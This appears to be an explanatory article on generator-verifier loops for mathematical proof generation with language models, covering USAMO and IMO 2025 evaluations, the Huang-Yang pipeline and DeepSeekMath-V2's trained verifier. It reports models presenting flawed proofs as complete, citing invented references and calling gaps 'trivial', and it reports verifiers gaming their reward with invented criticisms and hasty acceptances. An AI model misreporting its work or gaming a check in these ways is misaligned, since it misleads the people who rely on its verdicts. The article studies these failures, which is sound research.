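# Self-verification and generator-verifier loops for honest mathematical proof generation

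## Why models present flawed proofs as complete

A generator-verifier loop is a procedure for producing mathematical proofs with a large language model. The model acts as the generator and writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier, which can be the same model or a second one, reads the proof and reports errors, a score or a verdict. The generator then revises the proof, and the loop repeats until the proof passes the check or the attempt ends. Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a small trusted program check each step mechanically. But most mathematics is written in prose, so a person or a model has to read it to check it.

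Interest in these loops grew in 2025, when models that matched top students in contests with numerical answers turned out to write poor proofs and present nearly all of them as complete.

### Answers, proofs and overclaiming

A program can compare a final answer with a key. A proof is an argument whose every step has to follow from what came before, and a matching answer doesn't establish that. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for high-school students, makes a convenient example. It concerns the expression

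$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\binom{n}{0}^{k}+\binom{n}{1}^{k}+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^{k}\right]$$

and asks which positive whole numbers k make it come out whole, whatever positive n one picks. The answer is the even numbers, and here is an argument that gets there. At n = 2 the expression equals 4/3 for k = 1 and 10/3 for k = 3, so 1 and 3 fail. For k = 2 its first three values are 1, 2 and 5, and for k = 4 they are 1, 6 and 41, all integers. Odd exponents fail and even ones work, so the answer is all even k.

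That last step is invalid. The odd case is easy to prove, since at n = 2 the sum is 2 + 2^k, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 whenever k is odd, so every odd k fails. The even case rests on six computed values out of infinitely many. A program that checks only the final answer would still give the argument full marks, but as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains, a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point out of 7 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

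Overclaiming means presenting a proof as complete and correct when it has an error or an unfilled gap. The argument above overclaims even though its answer is right. A solver who makes a mistake but marks the step as unchecked has written a faulty argument without misleading anyone about its status. Another solver might prove that odd k fail and say that the even case remains open, which is a true and honestly stated partial result. A contest might give these last two solvers few points, perhaps no more than it gives the overclaimer, but their work is far more useful to a reader who has to decide whether to build on the result.

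### The human-graded evaluations of 2025

Tests on the March 2025 USAMO made the problem clear. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave its six problems to eleven reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. The prompt asked for every step of the proof and warned that merely stating the result would not suffice. The four judges were all former national IMO team members or finalists in their countries' team selection. Two of them independently graded each solution out of 7 points, using a scheme the team had drawn up beforehand. The solutions were anonymous, except that the team could not fully hide the identities of five models it added late.

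The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. More than the low scores, it worried the graders that the models "almost always claimed to have solved the problems". The notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues say that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, but they offer no measurement of that. Their prompt also never mentioned partial results as an option. A prompt that did might have drawn more admissions, though the two o3 attempts show that a model could admit failure without being invited to.

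The judges also recorded the first faulty step in each solution. The most common fault was flawed logic, which frequently took the form of calling a crucial step "trivial" and moving on. On Problem 6, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts cited works that the judges could not locate. Both practices make an unproved step look justified. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found much the same in research mathematics. They audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all eight relied on at least one substantial claim that the model had not justified. In one, the model introduced a false statement as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it, although that statement was what the question was testing. Eight proofs from a mid-tier model on three questions can't establish how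 common this is, but they show why such proofs are hard to catch at a glance.

Largely the same research group later graded models on the July 2025 IMO for *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), its project for testing models on fresh contest problems. This time the models had more help. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs, judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and submitted only the winner. Two human judges again graded each submission. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal.

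| Model | Final-answer contests, 2025 (average %) | USAMO 2025 (of 42) | IMO 2025, best of 32 (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | not tested | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| o3 | not listed | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | not listed | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4 | not tested | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | not listed | 12.6 | 2.9 |

Grok 4 got nine out of ten numerical answers right but only about an eighth of the points for proofs, and many of its initial IMO responses were little more than a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 unexpectedly fell from first to last. That version came out after the USAMO problems were public, so its training data may have contained them, but six problems are too few to tell.

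The tournament clearly helped. One judge looked briefly through some of the raw proofs and guessed that scores would have dropped below 10% without selection. But a knockout tournament has no way to reject every proof. If all 32 are bad, one of them still becomes the model's solution.

These models were publicly available. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points on the same IMO problems. The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own.

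### What final-answer rewards teach

A model can be very good at finding answers but careless about proofs, and the usual explanation is its training. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For mathematics, developers have mostly scored the final answer and not the reasoning. They instruct the model to put its answer in a marked box, a program compares it with the key, and the whole solution gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

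Consider what that does to a model that is stuck. Suppose its best guess has probability p of being right. Writing up the guess as a solution has expected reward

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p,$$

while writing "I could not solve this" has reward 0, because no answer key contains that sentence. Any guess with p > 0 is therefore the better policy. A wrong answer costs no more than an admission of failure, so the reward gives the model no reason ever to learn to make one. Rigour fares little better. It raises the reward only as far as it makes the answer more likely to be right, and extrapolating from small cases often finds the answer faster.

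*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), a paper on a model with a specially trained verifier, describes two limits of this reward. A correct answer is an unreliable sign of sound reasoning, because a model can reach it through bad logic or lucky errors. The reward also can't apply to the many theorems that have no numerical answer. The paper adds that this kind of training does not naturally teach a model to check proofs. Models trained on answers alone often accept incorrect proofs as valid, even ones with obvious flaws, so they can miss the flaws in their own proofs.

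The USAMO solutions show signs of such training. Many models boxed a final answer even when the problem didn't call for one. On Problem 5, the open model QwQ correctly derived that all even k satisfy the condition, then boxed the single number 2. Models also frequently asserted that a pattern in small cases held in general, which is the mistake in the worked example above. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to answer-based rewards and describe the pattern-spotting as a heuristic that may work for numerical answers but fails for proofs. They infer this from the errors, since they did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward. The inference seems good, but it leaves open how much of the overclaiming comes from the reward and how much from other sources, such as the mathematical prose that models learn from, where almost every published proof is presented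 as complete.

### Better proofs in 2026, and the same habit

Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (MathArena, May 2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98.2% on that year's USAMO. The report compares current scores with a best of just under 5% for models that predate the 2025 contest, but this omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25% and which the original study counts as available beforehand. GPT-5.5 still scores much lower on harder problems. On the proof problems that Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected from university courses, textbooks and doctoral examinations for *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, it scored 64.5 at undergraduate level and 48.9 at doctoral level.

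Honesty has not improved in step with competence, though. For MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, staff alter statements from the abstracts of recent papers to make them false, then ask models to prove them. A model passes if it notices the falsehood or says that it has no proof. If the original paper is right, every claimed proof is an overclaim. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2% on the USAMO, passed 37.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 4.5% of the time. Deference contributes to these failures, since a request to prove a statement implies that it is true. Even so, a model that writes a nearly perfect olympiad paper and then claims to prove most of the false statements it is given has not learned to tell its successes from its failures, or at least has not learned to report the difference.

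### The basic loop and its two kinds of error

A verify-and-refine loop adds the missing check as a separate step from writing the proof. The generator writes a proof, and the verifier reports what is wrong with it. If the report contains serious problems, the generator uses it to revise the proof, and the verifier checks the revision. The loop accepts a proof once it passes this check, or abandons it if serious faults remain after repeated repairs. The MathArena tournament lacked this option to abandon a proof. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) builds such a loop from prompts alone, in the hope that the model will either output a correct solution or report that it failed to find one.

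A model might catch errors in a proof that it could not write correctly, partly because finding one broken step is usually easier than finding a whole proof. People can find errors without knowing the solution, as Shao and colleagues observe, and a proof is more likely to be valid if long scrutiny turns up none. But when Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The case for a generator-verifier loop therefore depends on whether the checking is better than the writing, which has to be measured.

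A verifier can go wrong in two ways.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof is valid** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Proof is flawed** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

A false rejection wastes computation on repairing a valid proof and may lead the loop to abandon a problem it had solved, but only a false acceptance lets a flawed proof through as correct. Papers often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which term applies to which error depends on whether "positive" means that the proof is valid or that the verifier found an error.

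False acceptance is also the main difficulty with generator-verifier loops. A loop replaces the generator's claim that a proof is complete with a verdict of "verified", which can also be false. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the USAMO solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given it 0.9. A loop with a verifier like that would still present flawed proofs as complete, and the verdict would give readers an extra reason to believe them. It is therefore unclear whether verification reduces the number of false claims of success or moves them into the verifier's verdict.

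## Prompted verify-and-refine loops on the IMO 2025 problems

The simplest way to build a generator-verifier loop is to give an unmodified model different instructions for each role. Huang and Yang did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of the July 2025 IMO, and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. All three models had scored below 40% on the contest in MathArena's tests, but each solved five of the six problems in the pipeline. It is less clear whether the pipeline also stopped them from overclaiming. The best evidence comes from the sixth problem, which all three got wrong.

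### The six steps

One model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution. Repeating this step gives the pipeline several candidates to work on.
2. The generator reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which lists every problem it finds.
4. The model reviews the bug report, to weed out complaints that are not real. This step is optional.
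5. The generator revises the solution using the report, and the pipeline returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts or rejects the solution.

Step 2 works around a limit on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for its reasoning. Proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand, and Huang and Yang found that the model almost always ran out during step 1. Step 2 asks it to continue with another 32,768. Huang and Yang judged a random selection of first drafts to be poor and saw a noticeable improvement after step 2. Some of the pipeline's success therefore comes from extra reasoning before verification begins.

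Steps 4 and 5 protect the generator from mistaken complaints by the verifier. The review in step 4 can remove such complaints. If the generator disagrees with a complaint that remains, its instructions encourage it to reword the passage so that the verifier is less likely to misread it again. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where authors often revise a passage that a referee has misunderstood. But the review can only remove complaints, sometimes including correct ones, and can't add errors that the verifier missed. Rewording can also lead the verifier to accept a weak argument just because it reads better. Protection against false acceptance therefore has to come from step 3 and the acceptance rule.

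### Permission to give a partial answer

The generator's prompt has a section on overclaiming, headed "Honesty About Completeness". It forbids the model to guess or to produce "a solution that appears correct but contains hidden flaws or justification gaps". If the model can't find a complete solution, it should present only significant partial results that it can prove, such as a key lemma, one fully resolved case, or an upper or lower bound in a problem that asks for a maximum or minimum.

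The model must also begin its response by stating whether it has found a complete solution. If it has, it must give the answer, and if not, it must state a specific result that it has rigorously proved. It must then sketch its method and write out the detailed proof, which must contain no commentary or failed attempts.

Petrov and colleagues left this option out of their USAMO prompt. Huang and Yang do not count how often their models chose the partial verdict, so their results don't show whether offering it produces more admissions. The six steps also don't specify what should happen to a solution with that verdict. The rule is only an instruction, and models follow instructions imperfectly. Gemini made a harmless, even candid, slip of this kind in an early solution to Problem 2. The prompt bans failed attempts from the final proof, but Gemini wrote down an equation, added "This is incorrect.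 Let's re-derive", and carried on.

### Errors, gaps and the ban on repairs

The verifier receives the problem and the finished solution in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the proof. Its prompt tells it to act as an IMO grader and to judge a solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified. It must quote the passage where each flaw occurs and assign the flaw to one of two classes.

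A critical error breaks the logical chain of the proof. The prompt's example is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 2 is not greater than 4. When the verifier finds such an error, it must skip any later steps that depend on the error but still check independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. When the verifier finds one, it explains what is missing, assumes the conclusion is true, and continues checking. This lets one report cover the whole proof, so the generator can work on several faults in the same round.

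Grok 4's solution to Problem 5, which Huang and Yang present as correct, contains a gap of this kind. At one point the proof has a number c that is greater than (k + 1)√2, and it needs to show that ck/(k + 1) is greater than k√2. Multiplying the known inequality by k/(k + 1) gives this at once. Grok 4 instead started from the weaker fact that c > k√2, which yields only

$$\frac{ck}{k+1} > \frac{k^2\sqrt{2}}{k+1}.$$

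The right-hand side is slightly less than k√2, so this is not enough. To close the gap, Grok 4 wrote that the two are approximately equal "for large k". The argument as written does not prove the conclusion, though the conclusion is true and one line would fix the argument.

It is hard to tell from the paper whether the verifier missed this gap or the pipeline accepted the proof despite it. Huang and Yang reject a solution only for major gaps, which can invalidate a proof, and not for minor ones, which may just reflect concise writing. The verification prompt puts both kinds in a single class, so whether a proof passes can depend on a distinction that the prompt does not define.

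The prompt also forbids the verifier to correct errors or fill gaps. It gives no reason, but a fairly obvious one is that a capable model can often supply a missing step itself, and may then pass an incomplete proof because it has completed the argument in its own working. The ban also saves the verifier's limited thinking budget for checking, since the generator gets a separate budget for repairs in step 5.

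### When the loop stops

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes all five runs of the verifier. These repeated checks help less than five independent checks would, because the same model tends to miss the same errors each time.

The rule for giving up is much looser. Huang and Yang repeat the checking and correcting "a sufficient number of times" and reject a solution if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, but they don't specify the number of rounds. This matters for honesty as well as compute, since every additional round or candidate gives the verifier another chance to accept a flawed proof.

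Huang and Yang had used the verifier for some time before the IMO, and they report their impressions of its accuracy. It seldom missed a critical error, and they thought a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. The errors it reported as critical were not always critical, but they nearly always called for some revision. It also sometimes flagged steps that no mathematician would consider gaps. On Problem 2, Gemini's first attempt was almost right, and the verifier caught its small calculation mistakes.

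These observations are plausible, but Huang and Yang say they have no quantitative results on the verifier because benchmarking it was not their aim. To estimate how often it accepts flawed proofs, they would have had to run it on proofs that experts had already marked. People who use a verifier regularly also notice its false rejections more easily than its false acceptances, because it flags the sound steps it wrongly rejects, while an error it misses stays hidden until someone else finds it.

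### Five problems out of six

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 with each of the three models. Huang and Yang compare this with MathArena's best-of-32 results, which were 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Grok 4. Grok 4's score is 9 points out of 42, but the MathArena paper lists 5 points for that model, so the two figures presumably come from different runs.

The paper gives the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of the 42 points, but five full solutions are worth only 35 points, or 83.3%. The extra point is most likely partial credit on Problem 6, though Huang and Yang don't break the figure down. If so, the reported accuracy includes a point for a proof with the wrong answer.

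MathArena also tested the pipeline on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), where it scored 94.5% against a baseline of 57.7%. This is useful support because outsiders ran the test on a second contest.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but there are several reasons not to credit all of it to verification. The most important is that the baseline used less computation. For Problem 3, Huang and Yang drew 20 initial solutions. Suppose each of these went through the improvement step and then just three rounds of checking, review and correction. That would take

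$$20 \times (2 + 3 \times 3) = 220$$

calls to the model. The best-of-32 method needs 32 calls to write the proofs and, in a simple knockout, 31 to compare them. A fair test would give both methods the same budget. The pipeline also changes the generator's prompt, adds thinking time and lets the generator revise its work, so the comparison can't show how much the verifier contributed.

Two smaller caveats concern hints and training data. In the first version of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang suggested that Gemini use induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They argued that a larger system would try these standard methods anyway, and their revised paper includes a solution to Problem 1 without the hint. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when the problems were already public, so its training data could in principle have included solutions,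 though its wrong answer on Problem 6 suggests that it had not memorised that problem's solution.

These scores soon became outdated as a measure of ability. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) reports that by April 2026, two systems that write formal proofs in Lean had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. The pipeline's handling of a problem it could not solve is of more lasting interest.

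### Three false proofs of Problem 6

We can test whether a system reports its results honestly only on problems it fails to solve, because a system that always reports success is also right whenever it solves the problem. The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

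*Vibe Reasoning*, a later case study of this problem, confirms that the correct answer is 2112. The appendix to Huang and Yang's paper prints a solution from each of their three models, and all three conclude that the minimum is 4048. The paper labels these solutions as flawed, but each is written as a finished proof, with no expression of doubt.

None of the arguments depends on the size of the grid. For a grid of n by n squares, they give a minimum of 2n − 2, which would be 6 tiles when n = 4. But five tiles are enough:

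$$\begin{matrix} A & \cdot & B & B \\ A & C & C & \cdot \\ \cdot & C & C & D \\ E & E & \cdot & D \end{matrix}$$

Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square. Every row and column has one dot, so this arrangement refutes all three proofs. It also helps to locate where each goes wrong.

Gemini divided the covered squares into those to the left of the uncovered square in their row and those to the right, then wrongly claimed that no tile can contain squares of both kinds. Tile C lies to the left of the dot in the second row and to the right of the dot in the third. Gemini was right that a tile must avoid every uncovered square in its rows, but it wrongly inferred that those uncovered squares must all be on the same side of the tile.

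Grok 4 placed the uncovered squares along the diagonal and correctly showed that this arrangement requires 2n − 2 tiles. But it did not analyze any other arrangement, and the solution requires the minimum number of tiles over all arrangements.

GPT-5 produced the subtlest of the false proofs. It marked 2n − 2 squares and argued that no tile could contain two of them, so at least 2n − 2 tiles would be necessary. For one type of pair, the argument works only if the two squares come in a particular order. GPT-5 assumed that order "without loss of generality", which is valid only when the remaining cases are the same apart from the labels. Here they are not, but a reader who skims over the stock phrase would miss the error. In the grid above, GPT-5's method marks the second square of the second row and the third square of the third row, both of which are in tile C.

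Gemini's proof is also a good test of the verification prompt's instructions. A verifier that followed them exactly would quote the sentence claiming that the uncovered squares lie on one side of the tile and classify it as a critical error. It would stop checking whatever depends on that claim, including the final total, then look for independent parts and find two that are sound. Gemini had shown that 2024 particular squares must all belong to different tiles, so at least 2024 tiles are necessary. It had also described a way to tile each row separately that uses 4048 tiles. Together these prove that the minimum lies between 2024 and 4048.

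The generator's prompt lists a bound of this sort as an acceptable partial result, so Gemini could have honestly reported the bound, but it claimed a complete solution instead. One printed failure per model can't show how often this happens, and other attempts at Problem 6 may have ended in a partial verdict. But these three texts show that the honesty rule was not enough by itself.

Huang and Yang don't report whether the verifier accepted these wrong solutions, which is the most important thing to know about them. If it found the errors and the pipeline gave up, the loop worked, because the generator overclaimed but the system returned no false claim. If the proofs passed all five checks and the pipeline returned them as verified, then 3 of its 18 accepted solutions, over six problems and three models, would be false. The contest score would be the same either way. It is also somewhat worrying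 that all three models arrived at the same wrong answer, 4048, since this suggests that even a verifier built on a different model might have accepted it.

It is similarly unclear whether the systems that earned gold-medal scores in July 2025 admitted it when they had no proof. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved Problem 6. A false proof and an admission that no proof had been found could both have scored zero. *Vibe Reasoning* says that autonomous AI systems "publicly reported failures" on this problem, which doesn't settle the question because a company can report its model's failure whether or not the model admitted it.

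Models of that generation and the next could solve the problem with human help. In *Vibe Reasoning*, GPT-5 explored the problem and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the proof, with people supplying prompts along the way. The result was the correct answer with a rigorous proof. Those models could also run Python code. A short program can try every arrangement on a 4-by-4 grid, which is enough to rule out the formula that all three earlier proofs had claimed to establish.

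## Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

Huang and Yang prompted an existing model to act as their verifier and never measured how often it was right. DeepSeek instead trained a model to check proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Shao and colleagues published the rewards and prompts, so readers can work out which mistakes the training penalizes. It penalizes false criticisms twice but protects much less against errors the verifier overlooks.

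### Learning to score a proof

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the candidate proofs and refined them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs:

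- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

A critical error therefore brings the score down to 0, while a small justification gap costs half a mark.

The verifier receives the problem, the proof and these scoring rules, but no reference solution. This makes grading harder, but a verifier would also have no reference solution for an open problem. Under the rules, a proof that cites a result from a paper without proving it cannot get full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a reference on the USAMO, and this rule removes the benefit of doing so.

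The training uses reinforcement learning. The verifier writes an analysis that describes any issues and ends with a score s′. If the experts gave the proof a score of s, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided the analysis follows the required format. A verifier that is one level off earns 0.5, and one that confuses a perfect proof with a worthless one earns nothing. The reward is symmetric, so passing a worthless proof costs exactly as much as failing a perfect one, although only the first mistake lets an overclaim through.

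### The right score for an invented reason

The reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons given for it. For example, Gemini's false proof of Problem 6 deserves a 0 because it includes the false claim that no tile can have squares on both sides of the uncovered squares. Suppose a verifier gives the proof a 0, but its criticism is that the arrangement of 4048 tiles fails to cover some squares it should cover. That criticism is false, because that half of the argument is sound, but the verifier still earns the full reward. In a loop, the generator would then rework the sound half and leave the real error in place.

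A verifier rewarded only for the accuracy of its scores can do well without finding real errors. If most proofs of hard problems in the training data are flawed, it can give them low scores, usually be right, and make up plausible criticisms. Shao and colleagues call this loophole a critical vulnerability. Prompted models show a similar weakness. Across the eleven model configurations that Kong and colleagues tested, the average score for rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points when the models' reasons were also graded.

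DeepSeek's remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the issues in an analysis are real and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings, using the same kind of reward as before. They then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

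Because the two terms are multiplied, a verifier that gives the right score for a wholly invented reason has an R_meta of 0 and earns no reward. Averaging the terms would still have given it half the reward. The team also trained the improved verifier on the experts' ratings of analyses, so a single model can both score proofs and rate analyses.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. This is a weak test because training had optimised the verifier for the meta-verifier's ratings, so some of the gain could come from analyses that rate higher without being better. New expert ratings would have been more convincing.

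The averages are also hard to interpret because, under the prompt, an analysis that reports no defects normally gets a 1. If half of the analyses reported none, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, which is more than the published improvement. But the overall average could also rise if the verifier reported fewer defects.

### Missed errors in the meta-verification prompt

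The full prompt, which Shao and colleagues print in an appendix, shows that meta-verification does not penalise missed errors. The meta-verifier has to check whether the analysis describes the proof accurately, whether each defect it reports exists, whether its wording is accurate, and whether its score fits the defects it found. It does not check any praise for the proof. If an analysis finds no errors, the meta-verifier must treat that finding as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof.

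The rating follows from the reported defects. If they are all unreasonable, the analysis gets 0, and if only some are, it gets 0.5. If they are all reasonable, or there are none, it gets 1, with a reduction to 0.5 for inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit. Here is how that works out for a proof that contains a critical error and a minor gap, to which the experts gave a 0:

| The verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verification | Product |
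|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the critical error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports only an invented critical error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the critical error and an invented one, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only the minor gap, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports nothing, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two analyses miss the critical error, but the meta-verifier gives both full marks. They lose reward only because their scores differ from the experts' score.

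There is a sensible reason for this design. Checking a reported defect is easier than finding one, and to penalise a miss the meta-verifier would have to search the whole proof, which is the verifier's job. But the design also tilts the incentives a little towards acceptance. Suppose that a proof is sound except for one possible gap, which is real with probability q. The correct score is 0.5 if the gap is real and 1 if it isn't. With the score reward alone, reporting the gap has an expected reward of

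$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.5=\frac{1+q}{2},$$

and accepting the proof has an expected reward of

$$q\cdot 0.5+(1-q)\cdot 1=1-\frac{q}{2}.$$

Reporting a suspected non-critical error has a higher expected reward than accepting the proof when q, the probability that the error is real, is above 1/2. An accurate meta-verifier raises this threshold to 2/3, because a false complaint then gets no reward. This lowers the expected reward for reporting to q and leaves the reward for accepting unchanged. For a suspected critical error, which would lower the score from 1 to 0, the threshold is 1/2 with or without the meta-verifier.

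In principle, meta-verification makes a verifier more reluctant to report doubtful gaps. Score accuracy did not change, which suggests that the overall effect was small, although accuracy would also stay the same if false rejections fell and false acceptances rose by the same amount.

Meta-verification therefore improves honesty only when the verifier criticizes a proof. The generator has good reason to take the criticism seriously, and its repairs are less likely to target faults that don't exist. But readers have no extra reason to believe a verdict that the proof is correct, which is the verdict that can lead to an overclaim.

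### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

A meta-verifier can penalise a verifier for missing errors if it is told what the errors are. Kong and colleagues used this approach with the verifier that grades their benchmark of university-level proofs. Their experts read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error, any smaller errors before it, and an explanation. The meta-verifier compares the verifier's report with this record instead of judging the proof afresh. That makes its task fairly easy, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

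A report scores 1 if it matches the experts on every relevant error without significant false complaints. It scores 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false complaints. It scores 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error, and 0 if its verdict is wrong. This reward is more lenient than DeepSeek's towards a correct rejection with an invented reason.

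The team trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another with this fuller reward, then tested both on 94 held-out proofs. They later added more training data to the second.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Valid proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6 | 76.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| The same, with more expert annotations | 79.8 | 56.8 |
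| The same, with repaired proofs added | 77.0 | 81.4 |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, without making it reject more valid ones. These percentages count only verdicts, so learning to give better reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too. DeepSeek saw no such improvement from meta-verification. This may be because its meta-verifier never penalised missed errors, though the two projects also differ in their models and data.

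The gain is modest, however. Even if all 94 proofs had been invalid, 4.8 points would be fewer than five of them. Verdict-only training had already added 15.7 points, and the choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Most of the extra annotations were of flawed proofs, which pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. This added about 1,200 valid examples and raised the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted by 24.6 points.

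This verifier also worked under easier conditions than DeepSeek's. It can see a reference solution, and much of its training data consists of other proofs of the benchmark's problems. The experiment is good evidence that the verifier can judge new proofs of those problems, but weaker evidence that it can judge proofs of new problems.

Verdict-only training can also teach a model to accept proofs too readily, through a quirk in how it handles length. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found that their models were permissive early in training. Their acceptances were short, while their rejections were long because they had to locate a flaw. A common form of reinforcement learning gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. When a hasty acceptance happened to be right, this strongly reinforced the habit. Giving every word equal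 weight led to long, repetitive responses instead. The team settled on a mixture, in which each token of response i gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{0.6}{G\,|o_i|}+\frac{0.4}{\sum_j |o_j|},$$

where G is the number of responses to the same proof and |o_i| is the length of response i in tokens.

Yang and colleagues also found that malformed reasoning could earn a reward if it ended in the right verdict. Such reasoning then spread and sometimes ruined the model within 5 to 10 training steps. They added a second model that cancels the reward when the reasoning repeats itself, loops or concludes abruptly. This second model does not check the mathematics, so a fluent criticism of an invented flaw can still earn full reward. Verdicts still improved, and the accuracy of their largest model rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labelled.

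### A verifier that labels its own training data

Expert grading becomes slower and more expensive as proofs get harder and their errors subtler. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier suggest issues for the experts to review, and then automated the review as well:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports issues goes through m meta-checks, and counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
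3. The procedure takes the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis contains a legitimate issue, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the procedure discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2, and two analyses score the proof 0 while the other six score it 1. If the meta-checks confirm both low scores, the proof gets a 0. If they confirm only one, it gets no label. If they reject both, it gets a 1.

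This procedure entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no figures.

A low score requires several analyses to point to defects that survive a check, whereas a proof gets a 1 if no analysis finds a defect or the meta-checks dismiss every defect found. Running more analyses helps when the verifier catches an error occasionally. If it catches the error 10% of the time, 64 independent attempts would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never recognises that type of error, more attempts won't help. The flawed proof then enters the training data labelled as perfect, and training reinforces the blind spot because the next verifier loses reward if it finds the error.

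The generator is also likely to share that blind spot. In each round, DeepSeek initialises the generator from the newly trained verifier, and from the second round onwards the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. The verifier is therefore most likely to miss the errors that the generator also misses.

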